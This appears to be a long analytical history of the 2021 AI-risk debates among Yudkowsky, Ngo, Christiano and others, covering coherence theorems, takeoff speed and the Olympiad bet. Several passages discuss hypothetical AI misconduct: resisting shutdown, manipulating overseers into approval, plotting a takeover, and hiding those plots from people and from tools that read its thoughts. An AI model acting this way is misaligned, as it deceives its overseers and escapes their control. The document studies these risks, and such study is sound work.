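In his 2023 post *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged the theorems themselves. Many papers and posts on AI safety, he said, claim that an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in a way the agent cares about and worse in no way it cares about. Thornley went through the results that people usually cite for this claim and found that none of them states it.

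The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they apply to beliefs. For example, somebody who is 60% confident of rain and 60% confident of no rain will pay 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains and another 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it doesn't, and so will spend $1.20 to win exactly one dollar. Avoiding such losses requires consistent probabilities but puts no limits on what a person wants. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

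Most of Thornley's case concerns completeness. An agent can lack a preference between two things because it is indifferent, as most people are between two equal piles of cash. Adding a dollar to one pile makes them prefer it. But an agent may instead have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, where slightly improving one option doesn't create a preference. Somebody choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and may still have none if the egg comes with a dollar. Completeness rules out such gaps, and an agent with even one cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility.

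In a money pump for gaps, the owner of the egg and the dollar would swap them for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. Each swap is reasonable for somebody with no preference between the options. Thornley's answer is that the owner doesn't have to make the second swap. An agent can follow a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than something it has already turned down. Having given up the egg with the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley argued that this policy protects an agent from every money pump of this kind. He also showed that the policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can plan ahead. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson had published money-pump arguments for all four conditions in 2022, but his arguments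 for the other three assume completeness, so they don't work if completeness fails.

Many of the first replies to Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* were about the title. One commenter said that, by the same reasoning, there are no voting impossibility theorems, since the assumptions of Arrow's theorem do not always hold in practice. Another thought that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem obviously counted as a coherence theorem. Thornley answered that he was using the term as earlier writers had. This was a verbal dispute in Chalmers's sense. Both sides accepted that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is valid and that completeness is one of its assumptions, and once they dropped the phrase "coherence theorem" they could ask whether capable AIs would have complete preferences.

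Some replies did address that question. *Let's look for coherence theorems* restates the claim that Thornley had criticized as a precise statement about games, proves that the statement is false in general, and then looks for variants that might be true.

The most serious challenge to Thornley came from Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell, who argued in 2023 that an agent with incomplete preferences would often have reason to complete them. In a simplified version of their argument, an agent has two standards of value and no exchange rate between them. It expects one of two offers, each with a probability of one half. One offer adds 10 by the first standard and subtracts 1 by the second, and the other does the reverse. Once an offer has arrived, neither accepting nor refusing is better by both standards, so the agent may well refuse. But if it commits beforehand to accepting whichever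 offer comes, its expected gain is ½ × 10 − ½ × 1 = 4.5 by each standard. An agent that makes many such commitments behaves as though it had an exchange rate, and its preferences become closer to complete.

Planning ahead can therefore push an agent towards coherence, but it closes a gap only if the agent foresees the offers, can commit itself and finds gains that balance in this way. Some gaps may remain, and they could be useful. In 2024 Thornley proposed training AIs to have no preference between being shut down sooner and being shut down later, so that they would not give anything up to bring about either. Soares had called an AI that gives way when people try to shut it down a very unnatural sort of object. An agent with the right gap might give way without otherwise planning badly, although engineers would still have to find a way to train it.

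Other critics doubted that the mathematics was the right thing to study. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* points out that neither humans nor other animals are strongly coherent, and argues that deep learning is unlikely to produce systems that are. The point about humans complicates Yudkowsky's use of Apollo, because it means that very incoherent creatures reached the moon. He could answer, as he had said on 8 September, that they succeeded only to the extent that their efforts were coherent. But then a system can do remarkable things while falling well short of ideal coherence, and Ngo was hoping for an AI like that.

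### Meaning, evidence or AI?

The misunderstandings over "miracle" and "you" were verbal, and the two men cleared them up in minutes. "Expected utility" caused a more persistent problem because it meant both the everyday observation that people weigh what they want by how likely they are to get it, and the formal claim that a single utility function represents all of an agent's choices. When Ngo asked for evidence, Yudkowsky pointed to the everyday observation. "People want stuff," he wrote, and he said that his fears rested on nothing more exotic. But that observation doesn't settle what Ngo most wanted to know, because it fits the planner for described caves and the one that manipulates its readers equally well.

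The dispute was mainly about evidence. Yudkowsky was willing to draw strong conclusions from a simple theory that fitted two known cases, while Ngo wanted it to correctly predict a result nobody knew yet. In a comment on the transcript, Ngo said that he now understood consequentialism well enough to produce an analogy about as good as Soares's laser, but still found the idea much less compelling than Yudkowsky did. If he had only misunderstood the word, learning what it meant should have brought them closer together. He could not tell whether Yudkowsky saw more of the idea's implications or had different intuitions about how far to trust high-level abstractions.

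They said little about AI in this part of the session, apart from Yudkowsky's one forecast. They returned to it in the last hour, when Soares suggested that Ngo was hoping for a middle range of capability, between systems that memorize shallow patterns and the laser-like planners that Yudkowsky feared.

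## September to November 2021: forecasts about takeoff speed and the middle range of capability

Soares brought up this middle range in the last hour of the 14 September session, while trying to state what Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about. As he understood Yudkowsky, there would be no such "half-capable" window before the laser-like planners arrived, or at least humanity would not pass through it slowly. He guessed that Ngo instead hoped researchers would learn practical alignment early in the window, from systems that were not yet dangerous, and might use such systems partway through it to save the world.

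Yudkowsky's answer was milder than Soares's paraphrase. He said such a window was "allowed", and that he would have no right to yell at reality if one appeared.

### Two strawberries on a plate

Yudkowsky then named a task that he thought no AI would perform without the world ending. The task is to build a nanosystem or biological system that can make two strawberries, identical down to their cells though not their molecules, and put them on a plate. He said the critical bar was something like inventing a whole engineering discipline in a domain where fully detailed simulations take too much compute to run in large numbers. Nobody can simulate living strawberries the way a Go program simulates millions of games for practice.

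He defined "powerful AI" as AI that could do this task, so that he didn't have to argue about pivotal acts before saying that powerful AI is hard to align. He expected the first system able to do it to be a laser-like planner, and thought that any safer kind of system that could also do it would come only after the world had ended. Ngo thought the task was a pretty reasonable bar.

The strawberry test marks the top of the middle range but doesn't establish what AIs within that range could do. An AI that fails the test might still do useful alignment research. Ngo had tried to find out what Yudkowsky expected in the middle range by asking him for the most impressive things people could get an AI to do. Yudkowsky said this was very hard to answer. In 2014 he had not foreseen that computers would beat the best human Go players in 2016, even though Go is a fully specified game.

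It is also hard to tell how confident he was. In the chat he said he did not feel confident about whether humanity would spend much time with AI that could dramatically increase world output. In a note of 14 November he wrote that this understated his view, and that he would be "very pleasantly surprised" by five years in which such systems existed and people used them that way. He thought no single principle ruled this out, but several undramatic events would have to go against his expectations. The same day he softened another remark, that he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were on sale, to say only that this would not surprise him.

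The November note is about economic output, a narrower subject than Soares's window. Yudkowsky thought regulation limited output far more than technology did. He said companies could already design a vaccine in a day but then spent years getting permission to sell it. By his account, capable AI could therefore exist for years and barely show up in economic statistics. Ngo's plan needed AI that could help researchers, even if regulation kept it out of industries such as housebuilding.

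Ngo didn't think regulation was severe enough to cause a fast takeoff, though he had no strong argument ready. At the end of the session, he said the crux had turned out, "to a surprising extent", to be takeoff speed. He suggested that Yudkowsky write a longer response to Christiano's 2018 essay on the subject, and Yudkowsky began typing comments on it that afternoon.

### Four years before one

In his essay, Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world economic output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. In 2021 output was growing by 3% or 4% a year, a rate at which it doubles in about 20 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would mean faster growth than any in modern economic history.

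Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff in this sense at about 30%, and the chance of the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky imagined at 10% to 20%. He had believed his threshold had no historical precedent. He conceded the point when a commenter cited estimates in which output around the agricultural revolution doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long.

Yudkowsky had already objected to much of the essay's wording when he and Christiano discussed it that night. The essay says that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous, because "sooner" there is relative to the arrival of superintelligence, and people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later. Their view puts the large impact later when measured from 2021.

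The essay also describes a fast takeoff as growth that jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky objected that he expected growth to stay at around 5% until everybody suddenly died, with no year of 3,000% growth. He would accept Christiano's measure only if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counted as the first one-year doubling. A week later, Shah also remarked that people would presumably die before any such doubling.

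Despite these objections, Yudkowsky did disagree with the forecast. He thought it massively overdetermined that no four-year doubling would come first.

### Near misses

Christiano mainly argued that a slightly worse AI will come before an incredibly intelligent one and will already transform the world. Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse AI would come first but denied that it would necessarily transform the world. The first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, illustrates his objection. An hour before it went critical, it was almost critical, but nobody had an earlier version that produced nearly as much power.

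Yudkowsky's clearest illustration was the average number of further fissions that each fission in a reactor causes. If the average is 0.999, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 generations. If it is 0.2% higher, at 1.001, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold over the same number of generations. He thought self-improving AI would have a similar threshold, and he called the runaway growth beyond it "foom".

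The reactor example shows that Christiano's inference can fail, but not that AI research resembles a reactor. Christiano expected AI to speed up research gradually, while people were still doing most of it. In one simplified version, the output of AI systems doubles every year until AI takes over the work of improving AI, and then doubles in six months, three months and so on. Those shrinking intervals add up to only a year, so this process also ends in explosive growth, but only after people have had years of increasingly useful AI.

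Both men used evolution as evidence. Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees have perhaps 95% of what makes a human brain work but nothing like 10% of humanity's effect on the planet. The essay answers that evolution was not optimizing chimpanzees for usefulness. A process improves steadily at what it optimizes for, while everything else about its products can change abruptly. AI developers will optimize for usefulness, so usefulness should rise steadily. Yudkowsky replied that evolutionary history is still evidence about which designs are possible. Natural selection can add only a limited number of genes in the time available, yet it turned an animal suited to a chimpanzee's life into one that builds nuclear plants, so some small changes in design must produce very wide abilities.

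On 21 September Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky spent much of the discussion on whether that change was mainly an increase in brain size. Christiano thought it was, and pointed out that brains had been growing unusually fast in both primates and birds long before humans appeared. Yudkowsky asked why elephants and dinosaurs, which could have supported large brains more easily, had not reached human intelligence first. He concluded that hominids had better algorithms, which made extra brain tissue worth having.

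Cotra then noticed that Yudkowsky had argued for an innovation between dinosaurs and humans, while her question had been about chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky apologized for misreading it and said his model didn't require a major innovation that late. This weakens the chimpanzee example as evidence for a threshold just below human level. If most of the important innovations came earlier, evolution may have mostly added more of the same in the last few million years, which was Christiano's position.

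On 4 November, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed another argument that Yudkowsky based on evolution. For most of their history, humans and their ancestors were slower than cheetahs. An investor who cared only about running would have funded better muscles and tendons and ignored the apes until they were about to build cars. Similarly, companies might spend heavily on profitable robots and neglect the line of research that leads to AGI until very late.

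Christiano said that the analogy compared the wrong things. He wanted to know when AI would replace the people who design robots, not when it would outperform the robots. Evolution offers no parallel, since humans did not help natural selection design cheetahs. He expected mediocre AGI to be enormously valuable for speeding up research, years before it could take over the world. Yudkowsky said that an AI replacing human designers sounded to him as if the world was about to end or already had. They understood each other but disagreed about the middle range of capability.

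### How big a jump was AlphaGo?

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had surprised many people in AI. Yudkowsky regarded it as a warning to anyone who expected smooth progress, but Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump. Go programs had improved by about one "stone", a unit of playing strength, every year since 1980. Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's later programs were five or six years ahead of that trend.

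Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen the unit in hindsight to make events look predictable. Christiano replied that the graph dated from 2014, and redid the calculation in Elo points, a rating based on game results. The later system was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the old rate of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken roughly 16 years, but it took five. After allowing for extra computing power and flaws in the ratings, he settled on about ten years ahead of schedule, and agreed that this was a lot more than five years.

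This was a concession about the size of the jump, but Christiano denied that it damaged his theory. He expected jumps in neglected areas, and very few people had worked on Go before DeepMind did. He expected progress on important technologies to be gradual because they attract money and talent, so many people work on them. Yudkowsky's record on AlphaGo was no better, since he had not disagreed with forecasters who gave it a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol.

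On 3 November the discussion turned to EfficientZero, a new program that had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky wrote that this, if true, looked like "straight-up falsifying Paul's view". DeepMind's MuZero had trained on 200 million frames, though it had also reached higher scores. The writer Gwern then estimated that the most efficient version of MuZero would need only about four times as many frames as EfficientZero to match it. Christiano guessed that the previous two years had brought fourfold and twofold improvements, so he did not find another fourfold improvement strange.

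Karnofsky asked why Yudkowsky hadn't withdrawn the claim at that point. Yudkowsky said the confusion was probably his fault, and agreed that a fourfold gain over two years did not challenge Christiano's view at all. DeepMind turned out to have a similar result, so outsiders had not overtaken it. On 26 November Yudkowsky told Christiano, "you win a Bayes point", because the evidence had favoured Christiano's model over his.

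Yudkowsky added two qualifications. If progress is mostly smooth with occasional leaps, Christiano will gain a little credit in most weeks, and Yudkowsky will gain a larger amount once every year or two. And a dangerous innovation might not look like a leap on any graph. In the story Yudkowsky was then drafting, the world begins to end after Google publishes what seems to be a 20% improvement, which lets another system keep learning as it runs. Both points are reasonable, but they mean that years of smooth graphs would do little to refute him.

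### Optimization and wanting in Christiano's account

The word "consequentialism" hardly comes up in these sessions. Christiano uses "optimization" in his argument about evolution, where it refers to what natural selection or an AI company is selecting for. This fits Yudkowsky's own definition. Yudkowsky's answer was about what selection had produced, a core of general problem-solving ability that can suddenly start to work. They disagreed about whether knowing the target of selection is enough to predict how abilities will grow.

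Christiano made a distinction very close to the one in Ngo's definition of a consequentialist, which separates having problem-solving skills from using them to pursue goals. He and colleagues were discussing whether GPT-3 would foom, or improve itself into a superintelligence, if it could run for an immensely long time. All of them doubted it, and Christiano said GPT-3 would just go on producing web pages. But he thought that being smart enough to foom quickly and wanting to foom were "pretty different". He later said he expected GPT-5 to be able to foom, slowly, if somebody asked.

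Christiano had already worked on this separation in 2014, when he proposed approval-directed agents, which choose whichever action their overseer would rate most highly on reflection, instead of the action they predict will best achieve a goal. The overseer can consider consequences when rating an action, so the agent's behaviour may still be consequentialist in Yudkowsky's sense, but Christiano hoped the agent itself would have no goal to protect from the overseer. The worry Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed on 8 September applies here too, since such an agent might steer people into approving.

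Ngo based his view of takeoff partly on doubts about whether AI would pursue goals, but Christiano did not. He considered misalignment a serious danger at any speed, and said the question was almost independent of takeoff. In his June 2022 essay "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", he agreed that AI could go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition in years, perhaps even months. He also restated his middle-range claim, without needing the terms "takeoff" or "consequentialist", when he wrote that Yudkowsky was probably wrong about how useful AI would become, including for alignment research, before it was catastrophically dangerous.

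### Looking for something to bet on

Christiano was annoyed that Yudkowsky kept saying events surprised people like Christiano. He argued that if this were true, Yudkowsky should be able to predict where the next surprise would come. He offered to bet on any quantity Yudkowsky chose, preferably in AI. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know much about the period before the end. Cotra found this odd because expecting powerful AGI soon is a strong prediction, which should imply something unusual about the years before it arrives.

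They considered many tests, and each had some defect:

| Proposed test | Why it did not settle anything |
|---|---|
| World output grows 10% in a year before disaster | Yudkowsky could win only when the world ended |
| Income from Codex grows smoothly or in jumps | Neither would be surprised if it stagnated, and competition could keep income far below the value of the product |
| AI scores on a mathematics benchmark break above trend | Yudkowsky expected some trends to break but could not say which |
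| AI passes a demanding Turing test | Both expected this only very late |
| A successor to GPT-3 needs a large change in design | They could not agree on a useful meaning of "large" |
| Spending on AGI reaches $10 trillion | Yudkowsky thought this perhaps 20 times likelier on Christiano's view, but it would come late if at all |

Yudkowsky also misjudged some of what Christiano expected. He later listed predictions that he thought fitted Christiano's world better than his own, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and $10 trillion spent on training a single model. Christiano replied that he did not expect many programmers to earn that much, and that he did not expect training on that scale until after people had faced the danger from misaligned AI.

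Yudkowsky and Christiano could still disagree despite finding few bets, because two people can give the same forecast for next year's benchmark scores and differ over what happens once AI can do AI research. But the shortage of bets does undercut Yudkowsky's appeal to his track record. As Christiano said, if their methods gave the same forecasts for everything before the end, neither method could have the better record.

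### Which words caused trouble

Yudkowsky told Christiano that they thought in different languages, and some of their difficulty was clearly about terms. When Christiano talked about how fast the AI community makes progress, Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis on a graph of that progress would measure. When Christiano spoke of AI making the field twice as productive, Yudkowsky asked whether this included the editors who approve journal papers. Christiano explained that he meant the output of the whole field, given its actual bottlenecks.

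Yudkowsky expected that an AI would need a large change in design, not just more layers, before it really understood what was going on. Christiano listed several possible changes and asked him to classify them. Under Yudkowsky's classification, Transformer-XL was a large change with a small effect, and large changes were already happening more than once a year. Christiano concluded that the need for a large change could not be what they disagreed about.

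Christiano's own theory had a similar weakness, as a commenter pointed out. He predicted smooth progress in crowded fields, but after any surprise, a defender of the theory can define the field so narrowly that it was empty. For example, flight was fairly crowded before the Wright brothers if balloons and airships count, but hardly anyone was working on heavier-than-air machines. Christiano replied that abrupt progress is rare for valuable goals however one measures it, and that a new technology usually starts out worse than the old one, so people notice it and invest before it takes the lead. This answers part of the objection, but someone must still decide in advance which new technologies are worth watching.

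Cotra got furthest in stating the disagreement without the contested words. She asked how long an AI would take to improve itself into a superintelligence with no human help. GPT-3 presumably never would, but at some point an AI could. She suggested that Yudkowsky expected the first such AI to need a fairly short time, while Christiano expected the first to need a long time and later ones to need less. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement.

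Her version also allows a numerical comparison of the forecasts. Everyone agreed that an AI able to do the task in two years would precede one able to do it in two hours. Christiano's natural guess, based on current progress in hardware and software, was that the time would halve every year. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so about 13 years, though AI would presumably shorten this by helping with the research. Yudkowsky thought the two systems might arrive less than two years apart.

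In Chalmers's terms, the dispute was substantive rather than verbal, because it remained when the terms "takeoff", "foom" and "core of generality" were removed. Definitions caused less trouble here than in the argument about consequentialism, where the two sides applied the central word to different things. The main difficulty for Yudkowsky and Christiano was finding a quantity that both considered important and that anyone could measure before it was too late.

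### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one disagreement that could be tested by a set date. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. In November 2021 the two exchanged odds on an AI winning gold, and in early 2022 Christiano set down the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. An AI built before the contest had to be able to win a gold medal at any IMO from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits and similar conditions of the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing competition. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. Christiano also put the chance below 4% that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth, in any of those years.

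Even these terms were somewhat unclear. Yudkowsky had originally spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, because the Grand Challenge required developers to release their AI publicly before the contest and he didn't want the release requirement to decide the outcome. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he had been forecasting an AI built before the 2025 contest.

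In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the IMO. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* reports that the model worked under the same time limits as the students, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that OpenAI announced the result just after the closing ceremony and Google DeepMind announced its own gold the following Monday. Both companies' systems failed to solve the sixth problem. The market resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

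Christiano had worked out how much credibility each of them stood to gain. If the forecasts are taken as exactly 16% for Yudkowsky and 8% for Christiano, Yudkowsky still thought gold unlikely but gave it twice the probability, so he gained log₂(16 ÷ 8) = 1 bit when an AI won it. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(92 ÷ 84), or about an eighth of a bit. Someone who had trusted the two equally could now trust Yudkowsky twice as much, but Christiano thought it would also be reasonable to change very little, since neither of them had considered the question carefully.

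Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort and social factors mattered more than steady growth in the size of models. He also said that it would reveal little about his deeper disagreements with Yudkowsky. There was almost no trend in Olympiad results for him to extrapolate, and few people had been working on theorem proving, so a jump there was consistent with his theory. Large, well-funded companies won the medal a year after another AI system had reached the silver standard, whereas Yudkowsky had described an obscure prototype. Yudkowsky was right that AI might get good at mathematics sooner than Christiano expected, but that belief was compatible with either man's view of takeoff.

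## The later conversations: attempts to restate the argument in other words

While Yudkowsky and Christiano were looking for something to bet on, other participants tried to restate the argument about consequentialism in words they found clearer. Tallinn and Soares did so in September, Ngo in September and October, and Shah in November. Yudkowsky commented on most of these attempts, sometimes phrase by phrase, so readers can see from the logs which paraphrases he accepted.

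### Tallinn's translation into search

On 18 September Tallinn, who had been reading the Ngo debates, posted comments that deliberately used his own metaphors. The discussion of those comments runs until 27 September in the log by Bensinger, Tallinn and Yudkowsky.

Tallinn pictured a "pit of generality" and thought that an AI that came close enough to the edge was bound to improve catastrophically. Yudkowsky replied that this combined two claims. He was nearly sure that an AI well above von Neumann's level would climb to superintelligence, but much less sure how quickly bigger training runs would bring an AI to that point. They agreed to call the approach "the slide", the threshold "the edge" and what follows "the fall". Yudkowsky thought the slide might take months or even a couple of years. Tallinn suspected that the slide was not very steep, partly because humans had stayed near the edge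 for at least ten thousand generations.

They made less progress on the word "plan". Tallinn had taken a plan to be a policy, or rule for acting, that a consequentialist produces. But people's policies often include stopping to think, so he could not see how to separate a policy from a cognitive process. Yudkowsky called them points on a spectrum and doubted that the distinction mattered. Tallinn pointed out that Soares had made it sound important by saying that the consequentialism was in the plan and not the cognition. Yudkowsky suggested that consequentialism can be visible in the path events take, whatever the intent behind the output. Tallinn said this still gave him a "compile error", meaning that he could not make sense of it.

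A third attempt drew on Tallinn's experience with AI researchers. He thought many of them reject any argument of the form "if I were an AI, I would do this" because it treats machines like people. He had once got round this with a presentation showing an AI that searches every possibility in a simple grid world, including the state of its own off button. A well-known researcher who had dismissed the problem as science fiction then asked why on earth anyone would give an AI the wrong utility function. Tallinn wanted a similar account of how an AI might go from plotting openly to hiding its plots. Yudkowsky described five kinds of system, and Tallinn translated them:

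| Yudkowsky's description | Tallinn's translation |
|---|---|
| 1. Repeats what worked before, without imagination | Reinforcement learning with no model of the world |
| 2. "Imaginative consequentialist" that finds new actions which will work | Tree search over a model of the world |
| 3. The same, with plots that span several rounds of a game | Deep tree search that keeps its state between rounds |
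| 4. Hides its actions because it predicts how people will react | Tree search over a model detailed enough to include people |
| 5. Hides its thoughts from tools that read them | None: he could not think how to program an example |

Yudkowsky agreed that MuZero was an imaginative consequentialist in this sense, though it did not generalize much, and that the fifth kind was a lot harder to specify. The translation worked because both men could point to actual programs. It also shows that Yudkowsky was using "consequentialist" in two ways, since he had just told Tallinn that the paperclip time machine, which does not think at all, is "an extremely pure consequentialist". Adding "imaginative" restored the distinction between the work and the engine, which Ngo had been asking about since 8 September.

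Yudkowsky also predicted in these comments, with more than 50% probability, that an AI would realize it could gain by taking over before it realized it should conceal this, so its operators could see it plotting for a time. He feared they would train the AI until the visible plots stopped, and that it would go on plotting where they could not see it.

### Soares on the question Ngo was asking

Soares posted his own summary the same day, mainly to state what he thought Ngo had been trying to ask. He had noticed that the answers Ngo received didn't quite address his questions. When Ngo asked about half-dangerous systems, Yudkowsky answered that his model allowed strange, half-general AIs for a while. When Ngo asked about consequentialism, the answers applied most clearly to superintelligences, but Ngo wanted to know about the period between those half-general AIs and superintelligence.

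According to Soares, Yudkowsky was confident of two claims he had not defended. The first was that AIs able to end the danger, for better or worse, differ in kind from earlier AIs, and that the earlier ones hardly matter. The second was that somebody would build the first such AI in a political world much like that of 2021. Soares pointed out that the first claim is much stronger than the claim that sufficiently smart systems are coherent, because it has to cover "the dumbest system that can make a difference".

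That sentence states the disagreement without relying on either man's definition of consequentialism. Tallinn called the summary excellent and said it matched his own reading, but neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky replied to it in the log. Soares guessed that Yudkowsky's confidence came less from the concept of consequentialism than from trying to imagine concrete plans and finding that those able to save the world were all close to dangerous. If so, the long argument about expected utility on 14 September did not address Yudkowsky's main reason for his view.

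### Ngo's case for bounded tasks

Ngo had spent most of the debates questioning Yudkowsky, so on 25 September he set out a positive case of his own. Ngo and Yudkowsky's published version includes objections from several readers beside the text. Ngo began with chess, Go, StarCraft and protein folding, which AIs had mastered with far less generality than people had expected them to need. He expected this pattern to continue until AIs were superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of science. Yudkowsky was "pretty fine" with the idea of an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before the world ended, but not with the idea of one designing nanomachinery. He said it was no coincidence that, of the two, only designing nanomachinery could have a pivotal effect.

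Ngo proposed replacing "deep" and "shallow" with a continuous range from memorizing patterns to general intelligence. He argued that a system has to understand patterns more abstractly to memorize more of them, and that if the patterns come from the real world, the system gradually builds a model of that world. He admitted that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models, so he could take little credit for a view that fitted them. Yudkowsky found the new wording acceptable, but answered that someone could accept Ngo's account and still doubt that GPT-like designs would keep going deeper until they generalized as humans do.

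Ngo also developed Christiano's argument that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technology. He thought this was because they had no accumulating culture in which technical skill would be an advantage. AIs learn from human culture from the beginning, so later systems cannot make a sudden gain by acquiring it. Shulman replied that there could be other sudden gains, for example from making fewer errors in long chains of reasoning. If each of 1,000 steps has a 1% chance of going wrong, the whole chain succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. If the chance is 0.1%, it succeeds more than a third of the time.

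Yudkowsky rejected one paraphrase, in which Ngo described him as extrapolating from the chimpanzee–human gap without an account of the underlying mechanisms. Yudkowsky said he never sounded confident unless he thought he had a more detailed picture of the mechanisms than the other person. But he would not publish a correct list of what GPT-like systems lacked, because it would help people build AGI. Ngo apologized for the inference and asked how they could proceed. Yudkowsky's refusal makes sense given his fears, but it meant nobody else could check what may have been his best evidence for deep patterns.

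The word "oracle" caused a smaller problem. Yudkowsky asked what Ngo meant by an "oracle AGI" and repeated his objection to AIs that only write plans. Ngo dropped the word and wrote about AIs that answer questions. Yudkowsky said his reply applied just as well to those, and asked which restricted set of questions would be enough to save the world. The disagreement continued without the word, so by Chalmers's test this part of the dispute was not about the word.

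Ngo expected most of the danger to come from AIs trained by reinforcement learning on open-ended goals. He thought those were a long way off, because long-term real-world feedback is slow to collect and rich artificial environments are hard to build. By then, he expected, AIs trained on bounded tasks would have changed the situation. Yudkowsky doubted that building environments would cause much delay, since setting a hard problem usually takes less effort than solving it. He could accept one reading of the proposal to train on bounded tasks, but said "all of the work is being carried by the boundedness of the tasks", with little or none done by human feedback. They therefore agreed about what would make such an AI safer, but not about whether it could do enough.

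### Could shallow thinking do science?

When Ngo and Yudkowsky met again on 4 October, Ngo first asked how strongly GPT-3 supported Christiano's view. Yudkowsky counted it as some evidence for the similar view of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, because Amodei seemed to have more or less predicted it. But it did not persuade him that a model about 1,700 times larger would match a human. Ngo then asked whether Yudkowsky had predicted, between about 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky could not think of any such prediction, and said his view of AI did not generally yield predictions of that kind.

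Ngo then argued against Yudkowsky from one of Yudkowsky's own ideas, that a village idiot and Einstein have nearly the same brain. If so, both have the core of general intelligence. Ngo expected narrow AIs to become better at research than a village idiot, and said it would be a strange coincidence if they then stopped improving in the small gap between the village idiot and Einstein. Yudkowsky suspected that AIs without much general intelligence would get stuck below the village idiot, in which case there would be no such coincidence. Ngo called this a strong prediction.

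The phrase "village idiot" was part of the trouble, because it suggested to Yudkowsky someone who lacked particular mental abilities. Ngo proposed a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence instead, and Yudkowsky thought such a person was far beyond GPT-3. Ngo wanted to test this by giving people an economics textbook for a month and then asking them and GPT-3 simple questions, such as what happens to a price when supply increases. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks. He thought a fair test would have the person read a thousand Reddit arguments about inflation and then write more of them. He would not say whether 0.5%, 5% or 50% of people could beat GPT-3 after reading the textbook.

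He also denied that good answers would show scientific ability. An AI that could hold its own against an economics professor might be repeating points from the internet, and a well-reviewed paper would prove little because journals had accepted machine-generated nonsense. Ngo found this position reasonable but noted that it made tests harder to find, since much of what an AI could do to show progress in science before making a real discovery would count for little.

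Yudkowsky was "pretty sure" that GPT-4 would not produce reasonable, correct science papers, and slightly less sure that the same would be true of a GPT-5 that was simply a larger GPT-3. He could not absolutely rule out that within five years people would find a way to do science with 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. Both men thought mathematics was shallower than science and that AI would master it sooner.

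A concrete example had more effect on Ngo. He asked what mental steps it would take to invent nanotechnology. Yudkowsky's answer included discarding old generalizations, inventing new ways to represent a question and working out which questions to ask, all in fields where simulating a billion examples is impractical. AlphaFold can do none of this. Yudkowsky asked why an AI that could do these things would fail to notice that the world contains humans. Ngo found this fairly persuasive and became more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence would bring a sharp jump. But the example also made him expect AGI later, which would leave more time for narrow AI, and he wondered how much of his reaction came from a feeling that intelligence is magic.

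Ngo restated the argument once more, this time in terms of effort. He contrasted two models of science. In the first, researchers deliberately choose hypotheses and test them. In the second, flashes of insight come from pattern-matching that has little to do with the insights' consequences. Yudkowsky said that the first model was true and the second false, although "effortful" was not a basic term for him. He said that flashes of insight come to people who were already looking in sensible places, with intuitions trained by past success and failure. Ngo granted that human scientists probably work more like the first model, but thought this might be because evolution had hardly prepared humans for science. Evolution had prepared them well for sport, he said, and there a coach says what to practise but nearly all the work goes into training the player's reflexes.

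The rest of the session was about governments. Ngo expected their options to become clearer as people learned how AGI works, much as details about uranium enrichment had made arms control easier to plan. Yudkowsky replied that nuclear bombs, unlike AGI, do not produce more and more gold as people turn them up and then ignite the atmosphere at some unmarked point. Afterwards Soares named two remaining cruxes. One was whether "deep generality" is a good concept and quickly makes AIs dangerous. The other was how easily people could end the danger with politics or safer AI alone.

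### Shah's version, premise by premise

On 6 November Shah emailed Ngo and Yudkowsky a draft summary of their first debate, which opens the log by Shah and Yudkowsky. He published the revised text in January in Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #171* (2022). It gives Yudkowsky's argument in four steps:

| Premise | Yudkowsky's correction | Ngo | Shah |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People will very likely improve AI until they reach AGI. Then either the world ends or somebody first uses AI for a pivotal act. | None | Doubts it in part: more hopeful that people will agree not to use risky systems | Doubts it in part: expects some coordination to avoid the riskiest things |
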